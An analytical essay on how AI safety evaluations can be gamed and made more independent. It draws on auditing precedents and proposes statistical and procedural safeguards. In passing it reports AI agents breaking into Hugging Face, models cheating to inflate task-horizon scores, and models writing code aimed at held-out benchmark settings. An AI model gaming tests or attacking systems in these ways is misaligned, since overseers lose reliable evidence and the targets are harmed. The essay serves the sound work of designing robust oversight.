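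Readings can bunch just under a limit without anyone lying. Factories might clean their smoke just enough to comply, or industry might have persuaded the government to set the limit slightly above what most factories emit. In either case, the colleges' readings would have bunched there too, but they didn't. The auditors had apparently made up inconspicuous numbers that showed compliance.

The new system cut the share of readings that auditors falsely reported as within the limit by about 80 percent. The table covers all the pollutants. Its last row is a rough calculation from the study's figures and assumes that auditors never reported a reading within the limit as a violation.

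| | Normal system | New system |
|---|---|---|
| Readings within the limit, according to the colleges | 56% | 62% |
| Readings within the limit, according to the auditors | 85% | 67% |
| Chance that a reading reported as within the limit really was | 66% | 92% |

A report of compliance had a likelihood ratio of about 1.5 under the normal system and 7 under the new one, although both systems used the same limits and measuring methods.

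About six months after the last audits, average pollution was also 0.21 standard deviations lower in the treatment group than in the control group. Most of the drop was in water pollution, and the change in air pollution was too small to distinguish from chance. The estimate depends partly on a few control factories with extremely high readings. When Duflo and colleagues capped the top 1 percent of readings, the drop shrank to 0.11 standard deviations.

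The share of pollution readings within the limit hardly changed, because the dirtiest factories made most of the cuts and many of them still exceeded the limit. This makes sense because the regulator saved its harshest penalties for factories far over the limit. In the year before the experiment, it had cut off water or electricity to about a tenth of the factories. Honest reports would probably have reduced pollution less if nobody had acted on them.

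### Which part of the reform worked

The experiment can't show which change mattered most, because random assignment, central payment, the higher fee and the repeat visits were introduced together and the sample was too small to test them separately. Duflo and colleagues argue that the changes depend on one another. Without repeat visits, an auditor could keep the higher fee and still take a bribe. Even with repeat visits, auditors who weren't randomly assigned would have a reason to seek a reputation for leniency.

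The bonus for accuracy is a partial exception because it started a year later. Reported pollution in the treatment group had been falling, and then jumped by about 0.26 standard deviations relative to the trend when the bonus began. The bonus probably made auditors more accurate, but this comparison isn't randomised, so something else that changed at the same time could explain the jump.

The study rules out one popular explanation, that honest auditors replaced dishonest ones. Nine firms in the first year and fifteen in the second worked in both groups at once, and these firms reported more violations at treatment factories than at control factories. In Gujarat, at least, much of the bias disappeared when the incentives changed, although psychologists had suggested that auditors can't stay impartial once they are deeply involved in a client's interests.

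The result may not carry over to AI, and the researchers caution against applying it to other sectors. Pollution is a physical quantity that a second team can measure again. More importantly, the law set the limits. The reform stopped auditors from misreporting whether a factory met its limit, but it would not have addressed limits that factories set for themselves.

### Mortgage ratings before 2008

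Before the 2008 financial crisis, rating agencies worked under a similar arrangement to Gujarat's auditors, with far more money involved. Banks that turned mortgages into securities chose and paid the agencies that rated those securities. An agency usually earned its full fee only if the bank used its rating, so a bank could show a deal to several agencies and hire the most generous one.

The American commission that investigated the 2008 financial crisis reported that Moody's later downgraded 83 percent of the mortgage securities it had given its top rating in 2006. That figure doesn't prove bias, because an agency with no conflict of interest might also have failed to predict the nationwide fall in house prices.

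Two comparisons that Duflo and colleagues cite come closer to isolating the effect of the conflict of interest. Griffin and Tang (2011) compared how two teams at the same agency judged collateralised debt obligations, which repackage other debts such as mortgage bonds. The internal team that monitored existing ratings was more accurate than the business-oriented team that issued them, and the difference between their judgements predicted later downgrades. Strobl and Xia (2011) compared ratings of the same companies by two agencies, one paid by issuers and the other by investors. The ratings differed more when the issuer-paid agency seemed to have more business at stake. This study is better evidence about the effect of who pays, although it covers companies rather than mortgage securities.

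Credit rating agencies wrote their own criteria, but that independence wasn't enough to prevent gaming. Banks could study an agency's method and build securities that just qualified for the top rating. In 2008, New York's attorney general reached an agreement under which agencies were paid upfront. This removed some of the reward for a generous rating, but banks still chose which agency rated their securities.

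### Fire tests before Grenfell

In June 2017, fire spread up the outside of Grenfell Tower, a block of flats in London, and killed 72 people. The public inquiry's final report, published in September 2024, describes how manufacturers were able to sell combustible materials for use on tall buildings, partly because they paid the organisations that tested and certified their products.

Celotex made most of Grenfell Tower's insulation. Early in 2014, a wall containing its product failed a large fire test at the Building Research Establishment (BRE), a former government laboratory. For a second test in May, Celotex added fire-resistant boards at critical points in the wall. The wall passed, and BRE's report didn't mention the boards. The Grenfell Tower Inquiry found that BRE had been complicit.

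Kingspan, which made a smaller part of the insulation, relied for years on a test from 2005 to sell its product for tall buildings in general. But a pass applied only to the exact combination of materials in the test, and Kingspan had since changed the product. Arconic, which made the cladding panels, had test results showing that they burned much worse when folded into trays than when riveted flat. It didn't give these results to the British Board of Agrément, which certified the panels in 2008. The inquiry concluded that the board had failed to manage the conflict between keeping customers and being rigorous. (Arconic denies that it sold an unsafe product.)

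The panels were the main reason the fire spread so fast, so the Celotex test doesn't by itself explain the deaths. An inquiry into one disaster also has no control group and can't show how often paying customers get a lenient test. But investigators could read internal emails and question witnesses under oath, so the inquiry shows how the pressure worked in practice. It also shows a limit to independence, because a certifier with no commercial interest could still have approved Arconic's panels if it had relied on the documents Arconic chose to send.

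### Who assesses AI companies

METR, whose evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol produced three very different estimates, tries to avoid financial pressure from AI companies by not charging them. As of 2025, it said it ran on donations and had taken no payment from these companies for its evaluations, though they had given it free access to models and computing credits. METR therefore has no fee to lose, but it still needs the companies to give it access to their models.

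SecureBio, the biosecurity group that helped xAI build its set of restricted queries, asks some companies to cover the cost of an assessment and takes nothing from others, and it discloses which ones pay. It never accepts money that depends on the results. Developers see its report before publication and can point out confidential business information, but they can't make it remove unfavorable findings. Where it can, SecureBio also publishes its own report or statement alongside the developer's, so the developer's summary isn't the only one.

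In *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation*, Bak-Coleman (2026) argues that donations can also create conflicts of interest. He mapped the links between AI companies, charities and the members of the AI Evaluator Forum, a network of twelve evaluation organisations that includes METR. Billionaires invest in AI companies and fund charities, the charities fund evaluators, and staff move between the companies, charities and evaluators. For example, the chief executive of Guidelight, one of the evaluators he discusses, used to advise OpenAI on policy and ethics and then worked for a charity that funds AI safety. Bak-Coleman asks whether people would trust an environmental group called "Cleaner Futures" if its money came from a charity with similar ties to oil companies.

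The links are real, but mapping them doesn't show which way they might bias an evaluator. Many of these donors give money because they fear an AI catastrophe, so an evaluator that wants to please them might exaggerate a danger instead of hiding it. It might also neglect everyday harms that interest its donors less. A donor with shares in one AI company could prefer harsh reports on that company's rivals. Bak-Coleman says his point is about the structure and how it looks to the public, more than anyone's intentions, and he is probably right about how it looks.

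The record so far doesn't suggest that evaluators who rely on a company for access always go easy on it. After OpenAI's agents broke into the software company Hugging Face in July 2026, OpenAI let METR and Redwood Research examine internal records. Their report revealed the scale of the attack and how badly the agents had behaved. But OpenAI had already admitted to the incident and was under heavy public pressure, which made it unusually easy to criticize. The investigators also described their work as brief.

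### Embedded evaluators

In September 2026, Anthropic and then OpenAI promised to give outside evaluators more access, including by letting them work inside the company. Resident inspectors at American nuclear plants also work on site, but the government employs them, whereas an AI company can choose its evaluators and negotiate their terms.

The AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter of 18 September, set out what those terms should be. More than 100 people signed, including the AI researchers Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell. The letter asks for:

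- evaluators that AI companies don't own or govern, that have no other significant business with them, and whose pay doesn't depend on their findings
- several evaluation organisations at each company, free to say where they disagree
- public release of methods, findings and evidence, with only limited and temporary redactions, and direct contact with the company's board
- protection from retaliation, including lawsuits, and funding that continues after an unflattering report
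- the same access as senior employees who do comparable work, including candid conversations with staff

These conditions deal well with publication and access, and they would rule out the fee arrangements that rating agencies had before 2008. They do less about selection, since the company still picks its evaluators. The letter allows companies to pay evaluators and doesn't stop an evaluator from taking a job at the company afterwards. It protects an evaluator's choice of methods but doesn't specify who sets the threshold. An embedded evaluator could have complete access and editorial freedom and still report that a model meets a lenient threshold.

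Some signatories have a stake in the proposal, including the heads of organisations that could get the work, such as Transluce and Vals AI, and a co-founder of an AI insurance company. These interests are a reason to read the letter carefully but not to dismiss it, because academics with no obvious financial interest also signed and the conditions would make the work harder to do badly.

### AEF-1 and its loopholes

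The letter gives AEF-1, the Forum's own standard for independent evaluations, as an example of terms that could become the norm. According to Transluce's *Governance* page, AEF-1 dates from 4 December 2025, and Transluce founded and chairs the Forum. So the evaluators, like the developers they assess, wrote the criteria that others will use to judge them.

AEF-1 combines requirements with a checklist that evaluators fill in. The company under evaluation must not have organisational or financial control over the evaluator, and the evaluator must disclose potential conflicts of interest. AEF-1 also covers access, control over the analysis, openness about methods and the protection of sensitive information. METR, Transluce and SecureBio have used it.

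Bak-Coleman's *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* (2026) calls the AEF-1 standard full of loopholes. One question on the standard's checklist is whether anyone working on the evaluation "simultaneously" works for the company or its direct competitors. An evaluator who left the company last month, or who is negotiating a job there, can truthfully answer no. Scientific journals usually ask about recent years as well, and *PNAS* asks about the previous 48 months.

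In one of his examples, an evaluator was discussing a job with Anthropic while working on an assessment of the company published in November 2026, but the checklist recorded "No". In another, a researcher who had left OpenAI for METR is listed in the credits of a METR report that covered OpenAI, but not in its checklist.

His other main objection is that AEF-1 forbids control of the evaluator by the company under evaluation but doesn't expressly forbid control by a rival. The evaluator must, however, disclose any shares that a rival holds. In November 2026, OpenAI announced Goodfire as one of its embedded assessors. Anthropic had invested in Goodfire in April 2025. Bak-Coleman acknowledges that the public announcements don't show whether Anthropic has any control over Goodfire. He also objects that AEF-1 does too little about family ties, evaluators' hopes of future access, and donors with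 undisclosed stakes in AI companies.

The criticism of the employment question is convincing, and the Forum could fix the question by adding a few words. But the standard also contains a general duty to disclose relevant conflicts, which should cover a pending job offer regardless of what is on the checklist. METR seems to have told readers about the job talks with Anthropic, since Bak-Coleman links to the disclosures in METR's own assessment. However, a general duty relies on the evaluator to recognise its own conflict. A specific question is harder to overlook, and a false answer to it is easier to prove.

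Disclosure also doesn't guarantee an accurate report. In Gujarat, everyone already knew that factories chose and paid their auditors, and the reports were still false. Disclosing a job offer lets readers discount a favorable report, but they can't tell by how much. Medical guideline panels sometimes go beyond disclosure, and Bak-Coleman cites two American heart associations that let an expert with ties to a competing product join the discussion but not vote on the affected recommendations.

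### The dismissals at OpenAI

Assessors also depend on the developer's employees, who know which records exist and what the test results left out. Around the start of October 2026, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang. The *Wall Street Journal* first reported the dismissals, according to the Associated Press' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026).

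Korbak had been OpenAI's main technical contact for the investigation of the Hugging Face attack. He wrote that the company told him only verbally, and without details, that it was firing him because of how he had communicated with METR. "To be clear, talking to METR was my job," he added in a post that the Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026) reproduces. He believes the real reason was his warnings that OpenAI was losing the ability to monitor what its agents think.

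Balesni said the company told him he spoke too much to outside safety organisations, which he took as an accusation of leaking intellectual property. He denies leaking any. KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) reports that Wang said OpenAI fired her for accessing an executive's email. She said she had once needed the access for work and couldn't get the IT department to remove it afterwards.

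OpenAI denies that the dismissals were related to safety concerns. In a 9 October statement, which the Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’* quotes in full, it said an investigation had found that the three researchers broke clear policies on sensitive information. It also said the breach went beyond what they had described in their public letter. The company told NPR that each had violated policies more than once and the mishandling wasn't limited to their work with an outside evaluation group. It said it agreed with the letter's recommendations and was finalising contracts with outside assessors. METR declined to comment.

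The public evidence doesn't settle who is right. OpenAI hasn't said what information the researchers mishandled, and employers often keep such details private. The researchers have described their own cases but can't prove the company's motives. Korbak feared that OpenAI would use the firings as a pretext to pull back from METR. OpenAI later announced embedded assessors in November, so it has not pulled back from outside assessment as a whole.

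The effect of the dismissals on the remaining staff may matter more to assessors than the reason for them. An employee who has read that a colleague lost his job over contact with METR will probably say less to the next evaluator, even if OpenAI's account is accurate. The Forum's letter asks companies to allow candid conversations with staff, but its protection from retaliation covers only the evaluators. California's SB 53 protects certain safety employees who report a serious danger to the authorities or to responsible people inside the company, but outside evaluators are not among the recipients it lists.

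OpenAI also has a legitimate interest in confidentiality, because a company can't give outsiders deep access if it can't stop its employees from passing on secrets. OpenAI could reduce the conflict by writing down what staff may share with an assessor and showing the assessor the rules. A dismissal over such contact would then at least be based on a rule that the employee and the assessor both knew.

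### Who should choose and pay

People who want more independent assessment mostly propose licensed private verifiers, pooled funding or government testing. The table compares these with the two arrangements common now.

| Arrangement | Who chooses the assessor | Who pays | Main remaining weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct contract | Developer | Developer | Leniency brings more work |
| Donations | Developer and evaluator agree | Donors | Developer controls access, and donors have their own interests |
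| Licensed private verifiers | Usually the developer, from an approved list | Developer | Developer can pick the most lenient licence holder |
| Pooled fund | Whoever runs the fund | Developers jointly | Developers may run the fund |
| Government testing | Government | Taxpayers or a levy | Political pressure and a shortage of expert staff |

Fathom, a non-profit, campaigns for licensed private verifiers, and California's SB 813 would have set up a version of this system. The government would approve private organisations, which would compete to assess developers. They could pay competitive salaries and update their tests faster than a legislature. But Gujarat's auditors also had licences, and the threat of losing them didn't make the auditors report honestly. A licence only helps if someone regularly checks the verifiers' work and removes the lenient ones. Otherwise competition may favour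 lenient verifiers, especially if certification also protects a developer in court.

Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* proposes that developers pay into a common AI Assessment Fund. The Frontier Model Forum would start the fund by convening its founding members and providing the first money. Pooling the money makes an evaluator less dependent on any one company, and the fund could pay for work that donations don't cover. But the companies share an interest in lenient standards, so if their industry body also chose the evaluators, the pool would not protect evaluators from pressure by the industry as a whole. In Gujarat, the researchers raised the money and assigned the auditors, and the factories had no control over either.

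Government testing would do the most to secure assessors' access. The Future of Life Institute (2026), which campaigns for strict AI regulation, welcomed a draft in which the European Commission listed what it could demand when evaluating a model, including the model's weights, the infrastructure it runs on and every level of access that the developer gives its own employees. A developer can't withdraw access that the law requires, and officials don't depend on the developer for future contracts. They may still hope for a job in the industry or come under pressure to protect a company that their government considers important. Gujarat's High Court introduced private audits because government inspections seemed to be failing.

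A combination looks more promising than any one of these. Private evaluators funded by a compulsory levy could do most of the testing, while a public body assigned them and repeated a sample of their work. This is close to what Duflo and colleagues tested, and it requires far fewer government experts than having the government test every model. Someone outside the company would still need the power to reject a threshold, because assigning evaluators at random doesn't make the developer's threshold any stricter.

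Rechecking a sample of reports is less effective for AI than it was for factories in Gujarat, because there are far fewer assessments than there were factory visits. If a public body independently rechecks 20 percent of reports, an auditor who files ten false ones has an 89 percent chance of facing at least one recheck. An AI evaluator might assess only three models a year, and if all three reports were false, the chance would be 49 percent. To restore the 89 percent chance, the public body would have to recheck about half of all assessments. Random assignment also works less well when only two or three organisations can test for a particular danger, such as help with biological weapons. Each developer would soon know all of them, and they would expect to be assigned to that developer again.

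## Rules and procedures that make gaming harder

A developer with no power over its assessor may still have influenced the threshold, seen the test questions or discarded bad runs, so AI evaluations need rules covering these as well.

| Rule | What it protects | Main cost | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer supplies evidence, another body sets the threshold | Property and threshold | Expert staff and time | The body knows only what the developer tells it |
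| Dated record of the plan before testing | The whole criterion | Less room to fix a bad plan | The developer runs private tests first |
| Held-out and rotating tests | Measure | Outsiders can't check the questions | Questions leak or are easy to guess |
| Minimum elicitation | Test conditions | Computing power and skilled labour | Testers do the minimum and stop |
| Reporting of every run | Decision rule | Disclosure of unfinished work | The developer doesn't count some tests as runs |
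| Several measures instead of one | Measure | Good models fail more often | The measures share a weakness |
| Revisions only for later models, or old and new results together | Threshold and measure | Double testing | The developer delays a model until the new rule starts |
| Checks after release | Link between measure and property | Privacy, and some harm comes first | Rare harms don't show up |
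| Penalties for misleading reports | The published result | Companies write less | Nobody discovers the false report |

### Who supplies the evidence and who decides

Under the first rule, the developer supplies evidence but does not set the pass criteria. It could be required to disclose earlier scores, known weaknesses and anything it knows about how scores relate to real misuse. A public agency would then choose the threshold, and an assessor would design the test. Brundage and colleagues would also let the developer correct factual errors and respond to draft findings at set points, with its responses on record so that readers can see its objections.

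The agency needs to turn its judgement about risk into a numerical threshold. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, derives one by comparing the harm of releasing an unsafe model with the harm of delaying a safe one. Suppose the agency considers the first 100 times worse and starts with even odds that the model is unsafe. It should then approve the model only if the test shifts the odds towards safety by a factor of at least 100. If an unsafe model gives harmful answers to 1 percent of prompts and a safe one to half a percent, the model must answer 915 prompts without giving a harmful answer. If both rates are ten times lower, it must answer 9,204. The developer can use evidence to dispute the starting odds, but it does not help decide how bad each mistake would be.

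This requires a government to write down how it weighs public danger against delay, which few officials will like doing. It also requires the developer to hand over its unfavorable results, because an agency that sees only selected results will set the threshold in the wrong place.

An industry standard is a cheaper alternative. MLCommons, a non-profit that runs AI benchmarks, developed a safety test in a working group that anyone could join. *AILuminate* (Ghosh, Luger and colleagues, 2025) reports that the group chose the test's hazards by consensus, and the paper's many authors include employees of Nvidia, Meta and Google. One company would struggle to fit such a standard to its own model. But all developers benefit from a standard they can all meet, so this approach is better for choosing what to measure than for setting the threshold.

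### Requiring a margin for luck

In the earlier refusal test, a model passed if it gave at most 10 harmful answers to 200 prompts, a limit of 5 percent. A model whose true rate of harmful answers was 6 percent still passed a third of the time. A stricter rule would pass a model only if the test showed that its true rate was below 5 percent.

The usual tool for this is an upper confidence bound, roughly the highest true rate that is still believable after the test. If a model gives k harmful answers to n prompts, the 95 percent upper bound is the rate u at which a result that good or better would occur only 5 percent of the time:

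P(k or fewer harmful answers in n prompts, if the true rate is u) = 0.05

Statisticians call this the exact or Clopper-Pearson bound, and Kaur recommends publishing it with every result. With 200 prompts, the bound is below 5 percent only if the model gives at most 4 harmful answers. The 6 percent model then passes about 0.6 percent of the time. Hidden retries also help the developer much less, because the model's chance of passing at least once in five independent tries is about 3 percent, compared with 88 percent under the old rule.

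But the rule can fail models that are well within the limit. A model with a true rate of 2 percent fails 37 percent of the time because 200 prompts are too few to show reliably that its rate is below 5 percent. With 1,000 prompts, the bound stays below 5 percent for up to 38 harmful answers, so such a model fails much less often.

| True rate of harmful answers | Passes with 200 prompts, at most 10 harmful | Passes with 200 prompts, at most 4 harmful | Passes with 1,000 prompts, at most 38 harmful |
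|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | over 99% | 63% | over 99.9% |
| 3% | 96% | 28% | 94% |
| 4% | 82% | 10% | 41% |
| 6% | 34% | 0.6% | 0.1% |

A model that gives unsafe responses to 4 percent of prompts still fails the test more often than it passes. The test would need roughly 3,700 prompts for that model to pass nine times in ten. A developer with a borderline model can therefore pay for a longer test or make the model safer, and either is better than arguing for a looser limit.

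Running 1,000 prompts costs little, but writing 1,000 different ones costs more. If testers produce them by rewording a few templates, a model that handles one version will probably handle the rest. The standard correction divides the number of prompts by

1 + (m − 1) × ρ

where m is the number of prompts per template and ρ is the correlation between answers to prompts from the same template. With 25 prompts per template and a correlation of 0.1, 1,000 prompts carry about as much information as 294 independent ones. Kaur warns that this is only an approximation, and that a formal bound should model the clusters directly.

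The rule also can't show that very rare harms are absent. A model that does something catastrophic once in 1,000 prompts has a 59 percent chance of a clean result on 520 prompts, the size of a widely used public benchmark. Cutting that chance below 5 percent takes 2,995 prompts, and for a harm that occurs once in 10,000 prompts it takes almost 30,000. When a harm is too rare to test for this way, an agency has to rely on other measures, such as expert attacks on the model or limits on who can use it.

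### A dated record of the plan

A confidence bound protects against luck, but a developer can still choose the pass criterion after seeing the scores. The remedy is to settle the plan in advance and record the date. *Evaluation Cards* (2026) proposes a reporting format in which test makers state whether, before building the test, they published a timestamped plan covering its scope, methods and rules for excluding tasks. In *STREAM (ChemBio)*, McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) want companies to state which results would have overturned their conclusion and whether they registered those conditions beforehand.

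The evidence for this rule comes mostly from medicine, where researchers reported success in large heart trials much less often once they had to register their main outcome. Nobody has run a comparable before-and-after study of AI evaluations. The same reasoning applies to them, but the size of the effect may differ.

A company that has already run the test privately can register a plan it knows its model will pass. The plan should therefore list every relevant result the company already has, and the assessor should write the final questions after the registration date. A plan can also be too vague to rule anything out. Kaur suggests registering the categories of harm, the harm rates the test should be able to detect, the method for choosing prompts and the decision rule.

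Some plans contain details that would help a developer train for the test or help someone build a weapon. The assessor can deposit the full text of such a plan with the agency and publish only its hash, a short code computed from the text that changes if any word changes. Anyone who later receives the text can check that it is the original by recomputing the hash.

The main drawback of setting a plan in advance is that some plans turn out to be wrong. A tool may break, or half the prompts may be ambiguous. Testers should be able to depart from the plan if they disclose the change and, where possible, also report the result under the original plan.

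### Questions the developer hasn't seen

Held-out questions stop a developer from training its model on the test itself. *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (2025) argues that an evaluator's methods may also need to be kept private, because a developer that knows them can raise the score without improving the property being tested.

Keeping questions secret is hard because most outside testers reach a proprietary model through the developer's servers, where the company can see every prompt. Contracts can forbid the company to store or train on the prompts, and Brundage and colleagues also suggest adding marked dummy items that would later reveal whether it did. Questions can still leak by accident. *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) cites a study that found strong evidence of leaked benchmark data in about half of 31 models.

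Their own solution is a secure enclave, a part of a computer chip that encrypts everything it holds in memory. Before uploading anything, both sides receive a signed fingerprint of the software inside the enclave and can check that the software will send out only the agreed results. The developer then uploads the model and the assessor uploads the questions, and neither side sees the other's material. In their pilot, they tested Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite on AILuminate prompts that no model had ever processed.

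The computing overhead was below 5 percent, according to Nvidia's figures. Legal agreements and code review were a larger burden. The pilot also fell short of its own standard because the assessor couldn't inspect all of Google's code, some of which was proprietary. A Google service also verified the enclave's signature. So an assessor that tests a Google model this way still has to trust Google somewhat, though much less than one that sends questions through Google's ordinary interface.

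Keeping test questions secret doesn't help if a developer or a model can guess them. *Gaming Without an Attacker* (2026) studied AI systems that repeatedly rewrite a program to raise its benchmark score. In 3 of 12 tasks, the task description revealed the held-out settings, and in each of the three at least one model wrote code for them. Models could also guess settings that came from a short public list. In eight of the nine cases in one category of gaming, the program gave correct answers in the held-out setting but ran slower than the original. A held-out check for correct answers alone would have missed these eight cases.

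Regularly changing the test questions limits the damage from a leak. LiveBench, a public benchmark, adds new questions every month from recent sources. *EnigmaForge* (2026) describes this as trading permanence for freshness, because scores from different months no longer refer to the same questions. It proposes generating new puzzles automatically, so there is no fixed set to leak. This works for puzzles with a provable answer, but a program can't prove that a reply would help someone make a weapon.

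Testers can also publish only half the questions, as the FACTS Grounding benchmark does, and compare the scores on both halves. *AI Competitions Provide the Gold Standard for Empirical Rigor in GenAI Evaluation* (2025) recommends this for spotting models trained on the public half. If a model gives harmful answers to 2 percent of 500 public prompts and 6 percent of 500 secret ones, the difference is more than three standard errors, so it is unlikely to be chance. If the secret half is just harder, other developers' models should show the same gap.

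### A minimum effort to find dangerous abilities

In a dangerous-capability test, the developer gains if testers give up early, so the rule has to set a minimum effort. OpenAI says in *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) that it asks evaluators of its models to run at least a baseline through Codex, its coding agent, rather than a stripped-down interface. For claims about how much a model can do, it recommends the strongest credible setup, with the tools and budget a capable user would have.

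The amount of text a model is allowed to read and write during a test can by itself change the result. When the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body, raised this budget tenfold for models attacking simulated networks, performance improved by up to 59 percent and was still rising at the largest budget. OpenAI concludes that such a score is a lower bound on the model's ability. A criterion could require testers to keep raising the budget until the score levels off. If they ran out of money first, the agency would treat the model as more capable than its score indicates.

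A positive control tests whether the testers' method is good enough to find a dangerous ability. Testers try the method on a model known to have the ability, and if they can't find it there, failing to find it in the new model is weak evidence that the new model lacks it. In one of Kaur's invented examples, a team of expert attackers succeeds against 90 percent of dangerous models and 10 percent of safe ones, so a failed attack multiplies the odds that a model is safe by nine. If the team also succeeded against 85 percent of safe models, the factor would be only 1.5. Kaur notes that laboratories often build such reference models but almost never report how well their methods work on them.

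More effort can also inflate a score. METR first put the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.4 at about 13 hours, then lowered it to about 6 hours after human reviewers removed successes that came from cheating. A minimum standard should therefore include reading samples of the model's work. It should also set a budget that matches the attacker in question, because a budget that only a government could afford would overstate the danger from a lone amateur.

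A written minimum may become the usual level of effort, and it goes out of date as tools improve. Who writes the minimum also matters. Codex is a reasonable starting point because many people use OpenAI's models through it, but it is OpenAI's own product, and an assessor should be free to choose a stronger tool.

### Every run, and more than one measure

Hidden retries lose most of their value if the developer has to report every run. Suppose it tests the 6 percent model five times, using 200 new prompts each time. If it has to pool the results, the five runs count as one test with 1,000 prompts, which the model passes 0.1 percent of the time under the confidence bound.

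Current reports fall far short of this. In *Audit Cards*, Staufer, Yang and colleagues (2025) scored 20 evaluation reports from 2023 to 2025 on how fully they described the circumstances of the test. On a scale from 0 to 2, the reports averaged 1.25 for what the testers evaluated, but 0.35 for the access and resources the testers had and 0.15 for how the company chose and paid them. The scores measure disclosure, not the quality of the evaluations.

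Reports also need to specify what they count. Anthropic reported that 4 of 328 harmful prompts had led Claude 2, an older model, to give a response worse than a plain refusal. But Anthropic had sampled five responses per prompt, 1,640 in all, and didn't report how many of those were worse than a refusal. That figure is needed to describe users' risk, because users receive individual responses.

A developer required to report every run can avoid reporting an early one by calling it a rehearsal. Requiring developers to publish every test of every unfinished model would be expensive and might discourage them from testing at all. It is easier to let them test freely on their own questions and count only runs on the held-out set. If the assessor controls that set, it already knows how many runs there were.

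Using several measures makes it harder to train for any one of them. Suppose unsafe models pass each of three tests 30 percent of the time and safe models pass each 95 percent of the time. If the results are independent, 2.7 percent of unsafe models and 86 percent of safe ones pass all three. Safe models are then about 32 times as likely to pass as unsafe ones, compared with about 3 times for a single test, but 14 percent of safe models fail instead of 5. If the same weakness lets an unsafe model pass all three tests, the extra tests don't help. Zhou's three AI judges came closer to this second case.

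The rule for combining the measures also matters, because an average can hide a failure in one category. AILuminate grades models on 12 hazard categories, separately and overall. A model that gives harmful answers to 2 percent of prompts in eleven categories and 35 percent in the twelfth averages 4.75 percent, which would pass a 5 percent limit on the average. Requiring a pass in every category would prevent this, but it would also fail more models that should pass. If a model that gives harmful answers to 3 percent of prompts passes each category 94 percent of the time, it passes all 12 less than half the time. The agency would need to use more prompts per category or reserve the strict rule for the most dangerous categories.

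### Revising the criterion

Criteria need revision, but a revision shouldn't turn an earlier failure into a pass. Under the simplest rule, a new version applies only to models whose official testing starts after it is published. A developer that wants to use it sooner has to report the old result next to the new one, as xAI could have done with MASK. METR does something similar. When it expanded its set of tasks in January 2026, it announced the change and tested models again under the new setup.

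Double testing takes time, and sometimes the old test is broken. In that case, someone other than the developer should confirm the defect before the old result is dropped, and the same correction should apply to earlier models where possible. The rule also depends on what counts as a later model. Google's dispute with the Midas Project over Deep Think shows how much room this leaves for interpretation. A fixed testing date is harder to dispute than a model's name. A developer could still hold a model back until a looser version takes effect, but the delay would cost it money.

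### Audits after release

Passing a test doesn't guarantee good behavior in use, because real requests differ from test prompts. Kaur compared two public sets of harmful prompts with 9,089 real user queries, and found the test prompts more than three times as similar to one another as to the real queries. Without further argument, then, a low failure rate on a test is weak evidence of how a model behaves in ordinary use. Most users aren't attackers, so the comparison doesn't show how much the test prompts differ from real attacks.

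Checks after release can supply that argument. The EU's AI Act already requires companies to monitor high-risk systems in use, but the company usually controls the logs and chooses what to report, which allows a new round of gaming. Burnat and Davidson (2026), in *A benchmark for strategic auditee gaming under continuous compliance monitoring*, simulated it. A company reports a compliance figure in each of 12 rounds, and an auditor checks some of them. In a round it checks, the auditor learns the true figure and flags the report if the gap is larger than

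1.96 × √(p × (1 − p) ÷ n)

where p is the reported figure and n the number of people it covers. If p is one half, the margin is 3.1 percentage points for 1,000 people and 9.8 points for 100. A company that exaggerates by 5 points gets caught with the larger sample but can hide behind the smaller one.

The table compares several ways to audit by when each first catches the company, with rounds numbered from 0. One auditor checks every third round. A second does the same but also flags any report that covers fewer than 500 people. A third starts with two scheduled audits and checks every later round once it has seen a gap of more than 4 points.

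| What the company does | Every third round | Every third round, with a floor of 500 people | Escalation after suspicion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exaggerates by 5 points, 1,000 people | Round 2 | Round 2 | Round 4 |
| Exaggerates by 5 points, 100 people | Never | Round 2 | Never |
| Exaggerates only in rounds it knows the auditor will skip | Never | Never | Never |

The floor catches the shrunken sample at the first audit but does nothing about exaggeration between audits, which escalation reduces. Burnat and Davidson measure this exaggeration by multiplying its size by the number of people covered and adding up the unaudited rounds. The total falls from 400 with an audit every third round to 200 with escalation. But against the shrunken sample, the escalating auditor gets suspicious and checks every later round without ever flagging the company, because each check has the same wide margin.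 An auditor that becomes suspicious should therefore demand a larger sample as well as more frequent reports.

Another simulation used an auditor that picks four of the 12 rounds at random. If the company knows which four, it exaggerates in the other eight and never gets caught. When the auditor keeps the dates private, it catches the company in all 30 simulated runs, on average in round 1.3 if the company always exaggerates and in round 2.1 if it guesses four dates on which to be honest. Guessing rarely helps because the chance of getting all four dates right is 1 in 495. Keeping the dates private makes detection likely, but it doesn't by itself end the exaggeration in unaudited rounds, and someone still has to act on what the auditor finds.

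These data come from a simulation in which the companies have no profits to protect and don't react when caught, and the auditor always learns the exact truth. Burnat and Davidson say the results don't show how often real companies use such tactics. The lessons are still useful because they follow almost directly from the arithmetic of sampling.

The rules also flag honest companies. A minimum of 500 users flags an honest service that has only 400. Over four audits, an honest company with ordinary sampling noise has a 17 to 20 percent chance of at least one false alarm, unless the auditor widens the margin to account for the number of checks. The wider margin reduced that risk to at most 6.5 percent but delayed the detection of some exaggeration.

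### Penalties that don't punish bad news

Hiding a result pays unless

chance of discovery × penalty > gain from hiding it

If a misleading report lets a company earn an extra $100 million and the chance of discovery is 20 percent, the penalty has to exceed $500 million to outweigh the gain on average. California's maximum under SB 53 is $1 million per violation. Raising the chance of discovery works as well as raising the fine. If the chance were 80 percent, a penalty just above $125 million would be enough. That is a good reason to fund logs and repeat tests before asking for very large fines.

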